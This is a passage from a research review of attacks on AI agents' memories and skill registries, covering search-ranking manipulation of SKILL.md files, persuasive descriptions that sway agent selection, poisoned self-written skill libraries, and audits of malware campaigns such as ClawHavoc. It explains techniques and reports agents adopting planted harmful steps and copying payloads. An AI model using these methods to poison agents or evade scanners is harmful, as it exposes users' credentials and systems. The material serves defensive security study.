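Wang and colleagues succeeded with mem0 in 91–95% of cases, while the table gives 2.6% of later tasks. The gap is probably due mainly to how the later requests were chosen. Wang and colleagues asked questions that contained the trigger. Luo and colleagues, whose attack on mem0's graph memory reached 93.8%, asked about the entity they had poisoned. Yang and colleagues gave the agent whatever task came next. The high figures better indicate whether a determined attacker can corrupt one chosen request, while the low ones are closer to how often an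 agent might misbehave after reading a single malicious email.

### Laboratory stores and real users

The largest agent memory in these experiments held 8,000 legitimate records from a benchmark. A real store could be safer or more exposed, depending on how many legitimate records resemble the request. For a weekly report, there may be fifty that could be retrieved instead of a planted one, while for a yearly audit there may be none.

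The later users were also scripted, and none of them told the agent to correct its memory when a report failed to arrive. Real users sometimes would, so attacks with visible effects should not last as long in practice. Users would be much less likely to notice that a report had also been sent to an extra recipient.

The researchers also chose the targets, and results varied widely between them. The average can understate the danger from an attacker who can pick the easiest target. A real attacker can also retry after a failure, though repeated attempts may attract attention.

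All the success rates apply only once malicious text has reached the agent or its store. These experiments did not measure how often that happens, so the rates alone cannot predict how often incidents will occur.

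## Experiments on public skill registries

An attacker who plants a memory has to reach a particular agent or shared store. A skill published in a public registry can reach every agent that searches there, but an agent or its user has to choose it over legitimate alternatives.

### From publication to use

A registry skill is usually a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions for the agent. The table shows how a skill moves through ClawHub.

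| Step | What happens | What the author supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | ClawHub stores a new version and reads the name, description and requirements from SKILL.md | All of this text |
| Scanning | Automated scanners compare the stated purpose with the contents and the access requested | The stated purpose and the contents |
| Search | ClawHub ranks skills by similarity, shared words and downloads | The text that it compares with the search |
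| Choice | The agent picks a skill from the results | The name and description that the agent reads |
| Loading | The agent reads the full instructions | The instructions |

A skill's author writes part of the evidence used to judge it at every step, including the scan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents match what users would reasonably expect. This check should catch a weather skill that asks for an email password. But the author also shapes what users expect. If the description of a weekly-report skill mentions finance and the company's outside accountants, an outside address in the instructions looks normal. OpenClaw warns that a "Pass" label does not guarantee that a skill is safe, and Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill with that label.

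Agents usually choose a skill before reading its instructions, which also helps an attacker. To save space in the prompt, they see only names and descriptions at first. On OpenClaw, skills installed in the agent's workspace take precedence over those that came with the software.

### Twenty extra tokens

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested how much an attacker can gain by changing only a skill's SKILL.md file. They downloaded 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts.

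For the search test, the researchers added about 20 tokens to each file, roughly 1% of the average file length. They chose the tokens to raise the file's similarity to a short search such as "travel", using only the scores from the embedding model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, 86.14% of the altered files scored higher than their originals (the study's pairwise win rate), and the average score rose by 16.4%.

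Saha and colleagues then ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases, the top five in 65% and the top three in 56%. The top-ten figure is the least informative, because a skill picked at random from 20 would be in the top ten 50% of the time. It would be in the top three only 15% of the time, far below the 56% observed.

The attack weakened when the researchers tuned the words on a substitute embedding model. About 80% of the altered files still scored higher than their originals on OpenAI's model. However, the skill reached the top ten only about half the time, no better than chance, when the researchers tuned the words using only the substitute's scores, and 60% to 62% of the time when they had full access to the substitute. Scoring higher than the original is therefore weak evidence that anyone would see the skill.

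### How downloads offset similarity

Popularity can protect established skills. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking with this formula:

score = word match + vector match + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads)

The vector match is the part that depends on embeddings. Suppose it is a plain cosine, and that the added words raise it by the average 16.4%, from 0.40 to 0.466. That is a gain of 0.066. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms downloads add the following amounts:

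| Downloads | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.088 |
| 579 | 0.509 |
| 20,000 | 0.792 |

All else being equal, a new skill with the added words beats a rival with one download but loses to a rival with two. Between established skills, the ratio of download counts matters. A gain of 0.066 offsets a rival having about 2.3 times as many downloads if the logarithm is natural, or 6.6 times as many if it is base 10.

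In the first of two cases, the researchers gave the attacker's skill 579 downloads, the average for 3,000 randomly chosen ClawHub skills, and it won 74.14% of comparisons. This assumes the attacker has already attracted a typical number of users, which removes much of the protection.

The second case used the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, and the attacker's altered versions had no downloads. The researchers tracked the real skills' downloads, and the altered versions' win rate fell from 94% of comparisons at launch to 40% an hour later. The formula predicts this drop, since the first few downloads add more to the score than later ones.

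### Two skills that differ by one sentence

To test how agents choose between skills, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two skills that worked identically. One had an extra sentence in its description that exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to prefer it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. They tested four models with 2,000 trials each. The agents chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence made no difference. All four kinds of sentence made agents more likely to choose the skill, and exaggeration and direct instructions had the largest effect.

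An agent usually has more than two options. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave a model five skills to choose from. The model chose the malicious skill for 45.6% of requests when it carried a made-up endorsement, and for 9.9% when its description looked just like those of the other skills. The paper names two different Gemini models for this test, so it's unclear how well the result applies to recent models.

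Saha and colleagues also tested malicious skills on a local imitation of ClawHub's scanners. Between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a blocking verdict, depending on how they were written.

### Search and choice in one test

The 80% rate for reaching the top ten and the 77.6% rate for being chosen come from separate experiments, and the second was measured on a choice between two skills rather than ten. Their product, 62%, may therefore not be the rate at which a skill both reaches the top ten and is chosen.

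In *MetaCascade*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested search and selection together. They sampled 1,540 skills from four collections totaling about 102,000. The attacker copies each sampled skill, rewrites the copy's name and description, and uploads it under a different account. A search returns five skills, and an agent running GPT-5.4 picks one. The attack succeeds only if the agent picks the copy. The test used two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and 7,690 tasks that the attacker had not seen.

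The attack drafts descriptions, has a model choose between them and rival descriptions, and revises those that lose. The drafting model's instructions forbid claims that the original skill can't support, so a scanner looking for false advertising would find little.

Wen and colleagues also combined Saha and colleagues' search and choice attacks into one attack for comparison. The table gives averages across the four collections.

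| | SKILL.md attacks combined | MetaCascade |
|---|---|---|
| Copy ranked first in the search | 29.4% | 49.8% |
| Copy in the top five | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Agent chose the copy, all tasks | 37.2% | 74.2% |
| Agent chose the copy when it was in the top five | 41% | 80% |

Both attacks nearly always reached the top five search results, so most of the difference between them arose when the agent chose from those results. Measuring search alone would have made the two attacks look almost equally dangerous.

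The 41% is also roughly consistent with the earlier paired test, in which agents preferred the altered skill by about 3.5 to 1. An agent that favoured it by the same odds over each of four rivals would choose it 3.5/(3.5 + 4), or about 47%, of the time.

MetaCascade's revised descriptions succeeded in 74.2% of tasks, but the unrevised ones had already succeeded in 46% to 52%, so revision added about 25 percentage points. The researchers had written the tasks to suit the skill that the attacker copied. If the original was also among the five results, an agent that couldn't tell it from the copy would pick the copy about half the time, even without revision.

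The result held for other models and search systems. With four other language models, agents chose the copy in 60% to 86% of tasks, depending on the agent and the collection. With three other embedding models, the averages were between 70% and 76%. Wen and colleagues didn't test what happened after an agent chose the copy, so these figures don't measure harm.

### When the harmful instructions have to run

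Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Surviving the Router*. The malicious skill had to rank first among 2,000 benign ones, and the agent then had to run the harmful script inside it. The test used 75 tasks in eight groups. Each group had eight malicious skills, one for each kind of harm.

An earlier attack, designed without search in mind, succeeded in 10% of cases. The honest skills always ranked first before the researchers added the attack, but the altered versions ranked first only 11% of the time. Najjar and colleagues estimate that competition in search cuts the success of such attacks by 87% to 97%, compared with tests that load the malicious skill automatically.

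The researchers' own attack, which takes the search system into account, raised the success rate to 22%. The rate fell to 11.5% when they reworded the tasks and to 5.4% on new tasks of the same general kind.

These rates are much lower than MetaCascade's, partly because the agent had to run a script and the skill had to rank first rather than in the top five. Each skill also had to attract a whole group of related tasks, while MetaCascade's tasks all suited the skill that the attacker had copied. The lower rates are a better guide to how often an attacker would succeed by publishing one skill to catch many different requests. MetaCascade is closer to the case of an attacker who hijacks one task, such as the weekly report, by copying the skill for it.

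### Changing how search ranks skills

One response is to give more weight to evidence that a skill's author doesn't write, such as popularity. The Go programming language's package site added popularity to the similarity ranking in its search code (*internal/postgres*) because obscure, low-quality packages had dominated the top results. Its developers made the change to improve search quality and did not test an attack.

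Popularity helps in ranking skills only if their authors can't fake it. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a ClawHub function that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. Silverfort's researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads for their own test skill, which rose to first place in its category. Users and agents then ran it about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, it chose theirs and cited its high score. Under Saha and colleagues' formula, 20,000 downloads add 0.79 to a skill's score, about twelve times the similarity gain in the worked example.

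ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report in March 2026. A researcher named O'Reilly had already told The Stack, a technology news site, about using a similar flaw to push a skill's count above 4,000.

Another response is re-ranking, in which a second model compares the first search results more closely with the request and reorders them. *SkillRouter* (2026) describes a re-ranker that reads the full text of each skill, because names and descriptions leave out information needed to choose well. Wen and colleagues tested this re-ranker, a second re-ranker and two scanners. The table shows how often the agent still chose the attacker's copy.

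| Defence | SKILL.md attacks combined | MetaCascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 74.2% |
| SkillRouter (re-ranker) | 19.1% | 66.9% |
| SkillResolve (re-ranker) | 24.2% | 64.3% |
| SkillScan (scanner) | 21.6% | 54.7% |
| SkillSieve (scanner) | 25.4% | 67.5% |

SkillRouter halved the success of the first attack but barely affected MetaCascade. MetaCascade's copy keeps the original's instructions, so reading them gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The scanners might do better against a real attack, since Wen and colleagues changed only the name and description, and a real attacker would also have to include something harmful.

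Re-ranking can also leave an unsuitable skill among the options shown to the agent. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) reports tests, with no attacker involved, on pairs of skills that serve the same purpose but only one of which meets the user's requirements. Four specialised search systems included the unsuitable skill in 74% to 88% of their top-three lists. Giving the systems more text helped them rank the right skill first but did little to keep the unsuitable one off the list.

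The choice of search system still makes some difference. Najjar and colleagues tuned skills against three systems and then tested them on others. The attacks succeeded in 16% to 31% of cases on the systems they were tuned for, and in 5% to 14% on another system that combined a large embedding model with a large re-ranker.

Badhe and Tiwari tested two further measures on a collection of 327 real skills:

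- **Removing near-copies.** With 15 clones of a malicious skill in the collection, at least one reached the top five for 93.2% of searches. A filter that dropped skills with more than 85% similar instructions, together with checks on descriptions and permissions, reduced this to 26.6%.
- **Cleaning up descriptions.** Removing unsupported endorsements and marketing language, along with other checks on the text, cut the success of made-up endorsements from 45.6% to 8.7%.

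Like a duplicate check, the first measure could drop a genuine skill and keep an attacker's copy. It would do so if the copy ranked higher. The second measure does little against MetaCascade, whose descriptions don't need endorsements.

### Signatures, pinned versions and approved lists

A digital signature shows which key holder published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. Badhe and Tiwari tested signature checks together with other fixed rules on file hashes, version numbers, permissions and unsafe code. The rules rejected no benign skills but admitted 52.9% of malicious ones. Three of the six kinds of attack involved a missing signature, altered files or a return to an old version, which such rules are designed to catch. The other three relied on deception in the text or permissions, which a valid signature does not rule out.

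Signatures are also less useful when a registry doesn't verify publishers' identities. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that ClawHub didn't consistently check that publishers owned the names they used. Manifold Security, which found the problem, saw no malicious code in the plugins it reviewed. But if a ranking favours known publishers, a stranger using a trusted company's name could be ranked higher. None of these experiments tested such a ranking.

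Pinning means staying on one version of a skill until someone approves a newer one. According to OpenClaw, each version published on ClawHub is permanent and its author can't alter it, which makes pinning practical. Pinning protects against an author who gains users with an honest skill and later adds something harmful. However, it delays security fixes and doesn't protect against a skill that was malicious from the start. Saha, Wen, Najjar and their colleagues all tested skills of that kind, so their results don't show how much pinning would help.

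Replacing open search with a short approved list goes further. If the company's agent can search only 40 skills that an administrator has approved, a stranger can't add a competing skill to the results, whatever its description or download count. None of these experiments measured this either, but the attacks all depend on getting the attacker's skill into the collection the agent searches. With so few skills, the agent could probably read every description and skip the similarity search.

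The drawback is that someone has to review each skill and each update, and users have to wait for anything not on the list. A reviewer who reads only the description judges text the attacker wrote, just as the agent does. The list also has to cover skills the agent writes for itself, because those never pass through the registry.

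## Experiments on skill libraries that agents write themselves

An outsider who influences a task can also influence the skill an agent writes from it. To exploit this, an attacker has to get a harmful lesson through several steps, any of which may discard it.

### From a finished task to a skill

The pipeline usually has five steps:

1. The software records the run, including the request, the agent's actions and the result. Researchers call this record a trajectory.
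2. A model reads one or more trajectories and writes a general procedure, with a title and a note on when to use it.
3. The software compares the new skill with those already in the library.
4. It adds the skill, merges it with an existing one, or drops it.
5. For a later task, a search or a model selects skills and puts their text in the agent's prompt.

The autoresearch harness of Tam and colleagues, published in November 2026, follows this pattern. It uses embeddings only for merging. A model picks skills by reading their titles, descriptions and conditions of use, and the coding model's prompt labels the chosen skills as mandatory guidance. The researchers tested three ways of managing the library, each in a separate set of runs.

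| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | A new skill has a cosine of at least 0.8 with its nearest neighbour | A model rewrites the two as one |
| Deletion | No attempt has used the skill for five rounds in a row | The skill leaves the library |
| Promotion | A model nominates the skill, and it was in use during at least one attempt that set a new best score | The skill becomes a standing rule, included in every later prompt |

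Their final system uses deletion but neither of the other two rules.

### What the rules would offer an attacker

Tam and colleagues did not test any attacks, so the following scenario is hypothetical. Suppose an attacker influences one of the agent's experiences, for instance through a file the agent reads, and a harmful lesson from that experience reaches the library.

Merging could place the lesson inside a skill the agent already uses. The merging prompt instructs the model to remove names and file paths, so an outside email address might be removed, but a general instruction to skip a recipient check could remain. The model is also instructed to keep conflicting skills as separate cases, which would preserve the attacker's version alongside the genuine one. Merging also removed safeguards when there was no attacker. One merge dropped a warning that an approach was untested and replaced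 a required numerical precision with an unfilled placeholder.

Deletion would remove a planted skill that never gets picked, so an attacker would want one that seems relevant to almost any situation. How much this protects depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol picked 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, or about three over five rounds, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b picked 6.4 to 7.1 per attempt, or more than 30 over five rounds. Deletion could also remove a legitimate warning about a rare problem.

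Promotion would help an attacker most, because the lesson would then appear in every remaining prompt. The score requirement is weak protection, since the skill only has to be present when the score improves. In the baseline runs, about 35% of attempts in the first tenth of a run set a new best score, compared with about 10% of later attempts. If attempts were independent and the skill had no effect on the score, a skill used in five early attempts would have an 88% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.65⁵), and one used in five later attempts would have a 41% chance. The nominating model could still reject a skill that qualified.

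This harness empties its library between tasks, which limits the damage, but the libraries in the following experiments last longer.

### Warning signs lost in extraction

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful trajectories still look harmful once a model has turned them into skills. They wrote 65 trajectories that disguised a harmful action as routine work, for example by describing data theft as a backup. Another 65 used openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. Two existing systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, extracted skills from the trajectories, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the extracting model and the safety judge.

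The judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Extraction also gives the content more authority, because it turns a record of something that happened into an instruction for the agent to follow.

Harmless-sounding labels explain part of the drop. In samples of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the contents and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. Trajectories with openly malicious wording were less successful. The judge flagged 27.0% of the SkillX skills made from them, and Anything2Skill produced no skills when it read them as documents.

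The retrieval results are harder to interpret. SkillX selected a skill that counted as a violation for 56.2% of 32 tasks chosen to make this likely, and for 20% of 15 clean tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in its library were poisoned, so there were few clean skills to retrieve instead. The rate for Anything2Skill was 89.2%, but its collection consisted entirely of skills from the disguised trajectories, and malicious skills also came up for 95% of clean tasks.

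Ying and colleagues used the same judge and a list of suspicious patterns to decide whether a retrieved skill counted as a violation. A harmful skill that neither flagged would not have counted, so these figures don't show how often undetected skills cause harm. In an additional test, the agent's model wrote code containing a dangerous call in three of four poisoned tasks, but the researchers didn't run the code.

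### Why repetition matters

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies SkillClaw, a system that builds shared skills from many users' sessions. The attacker is an ordinary user who contributes a few sessions and can read the published skills, but can't see anyone else's sessions or edit the library. Each of the attacker's sessions presents a harmful step as the reason a spreadsheet task succeeded. The four kinds of harmful step are sending credentials to an outsider, deleting source files, switching to an untrusted source of software, and disabling safety checks.

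When three of 30 sessions came from the attacker, the harmful step appeared in the resulting skill file in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two other models. In a smaller test, one attacker session succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. Three attacker sessions among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials.

An attacker who can influence only one experience is therefore much weaker than one who can influence two or three. However, a single web page or document template could reach several sessions if many employees use it. The attack also worked more often when the sessions included an explanation linking the step to success (25 of 25 trials) than when the step was only inserted at one point in otherwise clean sessions (8 of 25).

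In tests of a different pipeline, Trace2Skill, the attacker supplied failed runs that seemed to fail because the harmful step was missing. Trace2Skill wrote the step into the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). It added advice to disable safety checks in only 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 in SkillClaw, probably because that advice made little sense as a fix for a failed spreadsheet task.

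Chen and colleagues claim only that the skill files were poisoned. They used harmless stand-ins for the addresses and files, and never executed the steps. They also turned off SkillClaw's optional checks on the quality of sessions and new skills, so a deployment that uses those checks might resist poisoning better.

### Lessons from runs that really succeeded

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no harmful step. The attacker picks a habit that is right for some tasks and selects successful runs that used it. Notes attached to those runs attribute the success to the habit. The skill extracted from the runs may then recommend the habit for tasks it doesn't suit. In one example, the habit was renumbering the rows of a data table. This was correct in the selected runs, but in a later task it changed the table the program was supposed to return, so the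 program ran without an error but gave the wrong result.

Zhang, He and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent answered a question correctly with a skill from ordinary runs but got it wrong in the way the attacker intended with the poisoned skill. The table gives success rates for two pipelines and two of the three models tested.

| Task | AutoSkill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trace2Skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoSkill, GPT-5.5 | Trace2Skill, GPT-5.5 |
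|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 73.7% | 71.1% | 34.0% | 26.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 17.9% | 95.7% | 52.3% | 17.2% |
| Write code to process a data table | 30.6% | 36.6% | 40.3% | 23.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 95.71%, comes from one of these combinations. The rate for the same task and pipeline fell to 17.2% with GPT-5.5. The researchers also chose test questions on which the habit could mislead the agent, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary mix of work.

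This attacker had far more influence over the evidence than the one in SkillClaw, because the skill came entirely from 15 runs that the attacker had selected and annotated. The attack needed the annotations in at least one setting. On the sentence-implication task with AutoSkill, accuracy was 24% under the full attack but 96% when the skill came from successful runs without the notes crediting the habit.

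Before testing their own attack, Zhang, He and colleagues tried two earlier ones, SkillJack and a method by Chen and colleagues, in 36 cases. The pipelines rejected 24 as unsafe, kept part of the target behaviour in 9 and all of it in 3. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts with Chen and colleagues' method, which had succeeded in 61.5% of their own trials. The sample is small, and the models and target behaviours differed. Both earlier attacks did much better when Zhang, He and colleagues adapted them to teach the same harmless-looking habits as their own attack, reaching 84% and 94% on one task. This suggests that the pipelines are better at rejecting openly harmful actions than bad generalisations.

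### Skills copied from other skills

A poisoned skill can also spread when an agent uses it as a template. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight malicious skills among 232 benign ones in a coding agent's library. Each contained harmful code inside a wrapper that looked like routine infrastructure. For each task, the agent retrieved the five most similar skills, read their code and wrote a new skill.

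Six models copied the planted pattern into a new stored skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 programming tasks, depending on the model. A planted skill was among the five retrieved results in 78.4% of tasks, so the differences between models came from how readily each one copied what it read. Nearly every copied payload also ran, sending fake credentials to a test server inside a sandbox. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the harmful code spread in 11.1% of tasks even without the wrapper.

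The set-up favoured copying, because the agent had to write a tool for each task and could read retrieved skills but not call them. Such tools were also relevant to all 153 tasks. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 41.8% on those tasks and 25.8% on the full set of 500.

When Wu, Shi and colleagues rewrote the planted descriptions to suit one kind of testing task, the copying rate with Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks). The rate was 46.7% for a control without the wrapper or harmful code, so the attack accounted for about 40 percentage points.

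Similarity scores did not separate planted skills from honest ones, since both scored between 0.40 and 0.65 against the tasks. A filter that discarded suspiciously close matches, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 or more, removed none of the planted skills. Requiring a higher minimum score would have excluded honest skills too.

### What each study counted as success

As in the memory experiments, each study defined success differently. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) first tries to plant a skill through conversation. A judging model then opens a new session and asks harmless questions designed to trigger the skill.

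| Study | Main measure of success | Furthest step tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The new skill file contains the harmful behaviour | Storage |
| Ying and colleagues | The system selects a skill that the checks flag as a violation | Writing harmful code, in a few tasks |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | A correct answer turns wrong in the intended way | Wrong answers and faulty code |
| Wu, Shi and colleagues | The agent stores a new skill that copies the planted pattern | Running the payload in a sandbox |
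| *EvoSkill Injection* | Harmless questions trigger the planted skill in a new session | Use in a later session |

A payload can also cause harm without being stored as a skill. Wu, Shi and colleagues tried a filter that rejected new skills resembling the payload before they entered the library. It cut stored copies to zero, but the agent ran its new code before trying to save it, so the payload still reached the test server in 49 of 153 tasks.

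### Why a working skill may be unsafe

A test of whether a skill works usually compares the result of a task with the desired result. If the weekly-report skill sends the figures to finance and also copies them to an outside address, it passes a test that checks only whether finance received the report. A safety test would also have to check for unwanted actions, including those that occur only under unusual conditions.

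Chen and colleagues checked whether a poisoned spreadsheet skill was still useful. The agent solved 20.0% of 100 normal tasks with the skill and 18.0% without one, so a developer who judged skills by their results would have had a small reason to keep it. Chen and colleagues describe the checks built into these pipelines as mainly tests of usefulness, which can reject one-off or irrelevant advice but don't establish whether the source deserves trust.

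More testing of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem that Zhang, He and colleagues found, because all 15 of their source runs had genuinely succeeded. The fault appeared only when the agent applied the lesson outside the conditions that had made it correct, so the tests would have to cover other conditions too.

### Why deleting the planted record may not repair the library

The software stores skills separately from the trajectories it extracts them from, so deleting a trajectory leaves its skills in place. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 disguised trajectories. When Ying and colleagues tested these skills on 25 tasks, they triggered a violation in 10 tasks before the trajectories were deleted and in 8 afterwards, so the researchers claim that 80% of attacks persist. Since the deletion didn't change the skill library, the difference may just be variation between runs. Extraction made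 the attack harder to remove but also weaker, since putting the original trajectory directly in the prompt triggered a violation in 17 tasks.

Deleting a planted skill can fail for a similar reason if the agent has already copied it. Wu, Shi and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from the study of epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies the pattern from a retrieved skill, q is the number of times a copied skill is retrieved per round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If c and φ are both 0.5, a skill retrieved three times per round produces 0.75 new copies on average, and the infection tends to die out. At five retrievals it produces 1.25, and the infection can grow.

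To test this, they removed the eight planted skills after the first round and ran five more, each time replacing half the library with skills the agent had just written. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, copying rose to 68% of tasks by the last round. It also persisted with Gemma 4 and Devstral, declined slowly with GPT-OSS, and quickly returned to its baseline with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax. DeepSeek had copied most readily at first, but its new skills were so specific that later searches didn't return them. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would continue with DeepSeek, so it is only a rough guide.

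Merging skills makes repair even harder. In one of Tam and colleagues' runs, one skill absorbed three others. If one of the three had been malicious, deleting the merged skill would also have removed the legitimate lessons, while keeping it might have preserved the attacker's. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they didn't measure, that agents following a poisoned skill produce new trajectories containing the same behaviour, and that these could then look like independent evidence for it.

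A thorough repair would restore a version of the library from before the attack and extract skills again from the runs that are still trustworthy. This requires old versions of the library and a provenance log.

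## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret than laboratory results. Scanners count suspicious skills that may never have harmed anyone, and researchers demonstrate attacks on products that criminals may never have attacked. Reports of real attacks often omit the number of victims.

### ClawHavoc

The best-known real attack on a skill registry is ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malware through ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from ClawHavoc.

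Most of the malicious skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was the malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The Windows malware came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open.

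The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two hid a backdoor in the middle of working search code, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's private settings file to an outside address.

By 16 February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to under 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a higher count from another security company, Antiy, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The companies may differ in how they counted skills that ClawHub had removed or that attackers had republished under new names.

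ClawHub's similarity search may have helped people find these skills, but Koi reports no sign that the attackers tuned the skills' wording to it. They relied on familiar names, and 29 of the skills had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, they also inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones.

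Unit 42 notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills spreading Atomic Stealer on ClawHub. Koi doesn't say how many people installed the malware, and the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the harm, since one popular skill can reach more people than hundreds of unpopular ones. Silverfort's test skill was run thousands of times, which suggests that a campaign of this size did reach some users.

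### Why the audits disagree

Other audits of skill registries give very different figures. Snyk (2026), a security company, found critical issues in 13.4% of skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. *ClawdPwned* reports an audit of OpenClaw skills that identified only 49 as likely malicious. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on a much larger ClawHub collection.

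| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, after human review | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Skills with a critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | The same | Malicious skills, after human review | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills with any vulnerability, including careless code | 8,126 (26.1%) |
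| Liu and colleagues | The same | Skills with a high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Skills with a "malicious" verdict | 206 (0.3%) |

Much of the variation comes from definitions. Snyk classes prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads as critical issues, and a download can count as suspicious because its publisher is unfamiliar. The count of 76 confirmed cases is incomplete because the reviewers didn't have time to check every flagged skill, according to Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026). They also counted copies under different names separately.

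According to Snyk's article, 1,467 skills had a security issue of some kind, including exposed passwords, and the detector found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The headline confusingly gives 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads and puts prompt injection at 36% of skills.

Liu and colleagues used the broadest definition of a vulnerable skill. It covered malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their tool can't reliably tell these apart. A skill could count as vulnerable for not specifying which version of an outside program it needs. The tool also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills in one sample, since such skills are meant to do dangerous things. Leaving that category out lowers the overall rate to 24.8%. On 200 skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the tool's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.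 Allowing for these errors, Liu and colleagues estimate a true rate of 23% to 30%.

The samples also came from different places and times. Liu and colleagues collected theirs in December 2025, before ClawHavoc came to light, from sites that list skills kept in public code repositories. They excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, some of which may have disappeared because they were malicious. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub while the campaign was active. Koc and colleagues later used a much larger registry and only the latest public version of each skill. Registry growth and the removal of known malware could explain much of the fall from 11.9% to 0.3%, although Koc and colleagues were studying disagreement between scanners rather than how common malicious skills are.

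The share of skills flagged as suspicious depends on the scanner, even within one registry. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) found that OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9% of the ClawHub skills it examined, while Cisco's flagged 16.7%. On skills.sh, Cisco's scanner flagged 14.0%, close to its rate on ClawHub, but another scanner flagged 3.8%. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one of them flagged 8,402 skills, and all five flagged 33.

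Some of this disagreement arises because scanners look for different things. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector, which looks for risky behaviour in an agent's instructions, flagged 14 of the 206, but it also flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 skills with the milder verdict of "suspicious". A company that relied on only one of these tools would miss much of what the other is designed to catch.

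### What happens when someone checks the warnings

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when examined alongside the software projects they belonged to. A skill that reads passwords may look alarming on its own but be normal in a password manager. Of 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. Two people then reviewed a random sample and judged all 18 projects that were still available to be harmless.

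This test is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't apply to ClawHavoc. It excluded ClawHub because skills there have no surrounding project to compare them with. An attacker could also build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a higher rate of correct warnings with a different detector. The detector flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already ran security checks. Scanners can therefore flag thousands of harmless skills and still let malicious ones through.

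Holzbauer and colleagues also found a way to replace skills without competing in a similarity search. Two registries listed 121 skills stored in seven abandoned GitHub repositories, whose addresses an attacker could have registered again. The registries' links would then have led to the attacker's versions. One of the skills had 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to prevent a takeover.

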